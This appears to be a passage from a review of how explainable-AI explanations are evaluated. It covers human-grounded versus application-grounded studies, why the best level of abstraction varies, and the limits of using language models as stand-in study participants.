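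These results fit an earlier proposal by Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*. They argue that listing everything an explanation omits would overwhelm people, and suggest pairing explanations, sometimes at different levels of detail, so that each corrects likely misreadings of the other. For example, a general explanation might show that location matters most for house prices, while a specific one shows that size mattered more for a particular house.

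Each detail removed from an explanation makes more questions impossible to answer from it, such as the one about flowers with smooth leaves. A study of abstraction should include some of these questions and offer "cannot tell" as an answer.

### Test tasks and real use

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of evaluation:

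- **Application-grounded:** the intended users do the real task or part of it, such as doctors diagnosing patients.
- **Human-grounded:** people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as predicting a system's output.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and researchers calculate a measure such as the number of features in the explanation. This works best when earlier studies with people have validated the measure.

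The flower and alien experiments are human-grounded. They are cheaper than studies with doctors or drivers, and they make it easier to isolate the effect of one change to an explanation. But results from a simplified task can differ from results on the real one, as Buçinca and colleagues showed with photographs of food.

An AI judged whether the fat in each meal was above a certain percentage. It was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, people judged the fat content themselves, with advice from the AI, and 65 of them saw explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

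| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the food |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred ingredients | 38% | 63% |
| Correct with similar meals when the AI erred | 40% | 63% |
| Correct with ingredients when the AI erred | 41% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the prediction task and the decision task. In the decision task, people caught more of the AI's errors when shown similar meals, but the prediction task did not reveal this difference in performance. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

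They think this is because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer but can judge a meal without reading the explanation closely. A further study supports this. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. People in think-aloud studies may therefore read explanations more carefully than the product's users will.

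A simplified task can still show whether people are able to use an explanation when they try. To find out whether they will use it, the experimenter has to give them the real decision and let them ignore the explanation. For example, passengers in a driving simulator could read or talk as they would in a real car, and hear each explanation only once.

Even the food study's decision task was an online exercise that didn't affect participants' diets. Some recent studies came closer to real use, such as the self-driving research with the traffic cone (*Nature*, 2026) and the studies of sleep recordings (2025) and security warnings (2026). The sleep and security studies were small, and neither isolated the effect of the level of abstraction.

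### Why the best level varies

A finding that one level worked best applies to the purpose, readers and kind of abstraction in that study. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several features of a task that may change what people need from an explanation. One is time, since a nurse at a bedside has seconds to read an explanation and a scientist may spend hours on one. Another is scope. Someone contesting a loan decision wants the reasons for that decision, while someone checking for discrimination needs the general pattern.

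Results can also depend on who reads the explanations. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do, and cites a study in which novices were more likely to be satisfied without good reason. The participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) were 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, so their results might not apply to people who have never used one.

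The same survey suggests that a moderate level of detail can help people understand AI, and cites a study in which a balance of coarse and fine explanations worked best. This is hard to use as general advice because what counts as moderate depends on which explanations are being compared. Among the three explanations of the car's stop, "a vehicle is ahead" is the middle one. If an experimenter replaced "the road is blocked" with an explanation that gave the cyclist's speed and distance, "a vehicle is ahead" would become the most abstract of the three.

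The method of abstraction also matters. Replacing habitats with "water or mud" seemed to help people classify plants, but in the alien experiments people were slower when the explanation named combinations of conditions. The plant result therefore doesn't show that higher-level concepts help in general.

Designers have to choose an explanation, and they can't run a new study for every reader. A default is reasonable if the same comparison has given the same result across several tasks and groups. With a single study, it is better to state the conditions, as in "Clustering the habitats helped online participants learn a rule from two examples," so that designers can judge how closely their product resembles the study.

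### Language models as stand-in participants

Researchers could save time and money by giving the explanations to language models instead of people. In an early test, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) had seven models repeat a study that compared two kinds of explanation. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but some agreed with people more than others did.

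In November 2026, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley did this on a larger scale in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, with 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies. They checked whether the explanations ranked in the same order with the models as with humans. The models include GPT-5.5, Claude 4.8 Opus and much older ones such as GPT-4o. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Purpose of the explanations | Average | Range across models |
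|---|---|---|
| Recommending a film | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Teaching a rule | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Helping people use AI advice | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Helping people improve a model | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Advising rejected loan applicants | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

The overall average correlation is 0.65, which is encouraging but hard to interpret. The teaching, advice and improvement studies each compared only three conditions. Half of the six possible orders give a positive correlation, so a random order would often look like agreement. A score of 0.5 means the model swapped two neighbouring conditions. The best evidence comes from the teaching study, where eight of the 14 models got the order exactly right, compared with the two or three expected from guessing.

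The loan study's figure shows how strongly each model preferred plans that required smaller changes, which doesn't measure agreement with people in the same way. People in the original study had only a moderate preference for such plans, so a model with a higher correlation isn't necessarily more like them.

The human results are also uncertain. In the original teaching study, people averaged 63.6, 61.4 and 59.0 per cent in the three conditions, and with gaps that small, the order might change if researchers repeated the study. Kenny and colleagues treated the human order as fixed when they calculated their confidence intervals, so the intervals leave out this uncertainty. They also gave the models a different teaching task with invented data, because the models might already have known the blood alcohol formula that people had learned.

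Kenny and colleagues explain when a model will get the order right. The model's average score for each explanation is the human average plus some error. If the errors are similar, the order survives. Suppose people score 70 per cent with a detailed explanation and 78 with an abstract one:

| | People | Model with similar errors | Model with different errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 70 | 85 | 95 |
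| Abstract | 78 | 93 | 90 |

In the middle column, both errors are 15 points and the abstract version still ranks higher. In the last column, the errors are 25 and 12 points. They differ by 13, which is more than the human gap of 8, so the order reverses.

Experiments on abstraction are especially prone to this reversal. Language models have little trouble with long explanations, so their responses may not reflect how hard detail is for people. Kenny and colleagues found the models most reliable when explanations were very different in kind and had large effects on people, but two levels of the same explanation may differ by one word.

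More capable models aren't necessarily better stand-ins. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall agreement (0.88), ahead of GPT-5.5 (0.71) and Claude 4.8 Opus (0.61). In the text-classification version of the advice study, the models did so well without help that explanations could improve their scores only slightly. The researchers left that version out of the main results.

Ratings have similar problems. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's ratings of four explanations with those of 48 people, on eight qualities such as clarity and transparency. Across the 32 pairs of average ratings, the correlation was 0.69. But this figure combines all eight qualities. If people and the model both rated every explanation high for clarity and low for transparency, the correlation would be high even if they disagreed about which explanation was best. The correlations for individual qualities ranged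 from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for how well the explanation supported action, but each was based on only four explanations, so either extreme could be due to chance.

Research on topics other than explanation gives further reasons for caution. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues against replacing human participants with LLMs and shows that different models can give substantially different answers. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, failed to simulate the behaviour of 30 people accurately.

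Models' answers may also vary less than people's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a study in which Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared models with 3,200 people from 16 identity groups and concluded that models can misrepresent such groups and understate the differences within them. An experimenter who used simulated answers to estimate the spread of scores could therefore recruit too few people.

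Simulated participants are more useful for preparing a study. Kenny and colleagues recommend using them to narrow down a list of candidate explanations before testing with people. They found that about 100 simulated responses were usually enough to get a stable order, meaning one that matched the model's own results from a larger sample, but not necessarily the results from people.

*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) proposes a more modest use, in which researchers read the models' reasoning to check whether simulated people from different groups interpret a question as intended. If some take "Would the car stop for a vehicle?" to exclude bicycles, the researchers can reword the question before paying human participants to answer it.
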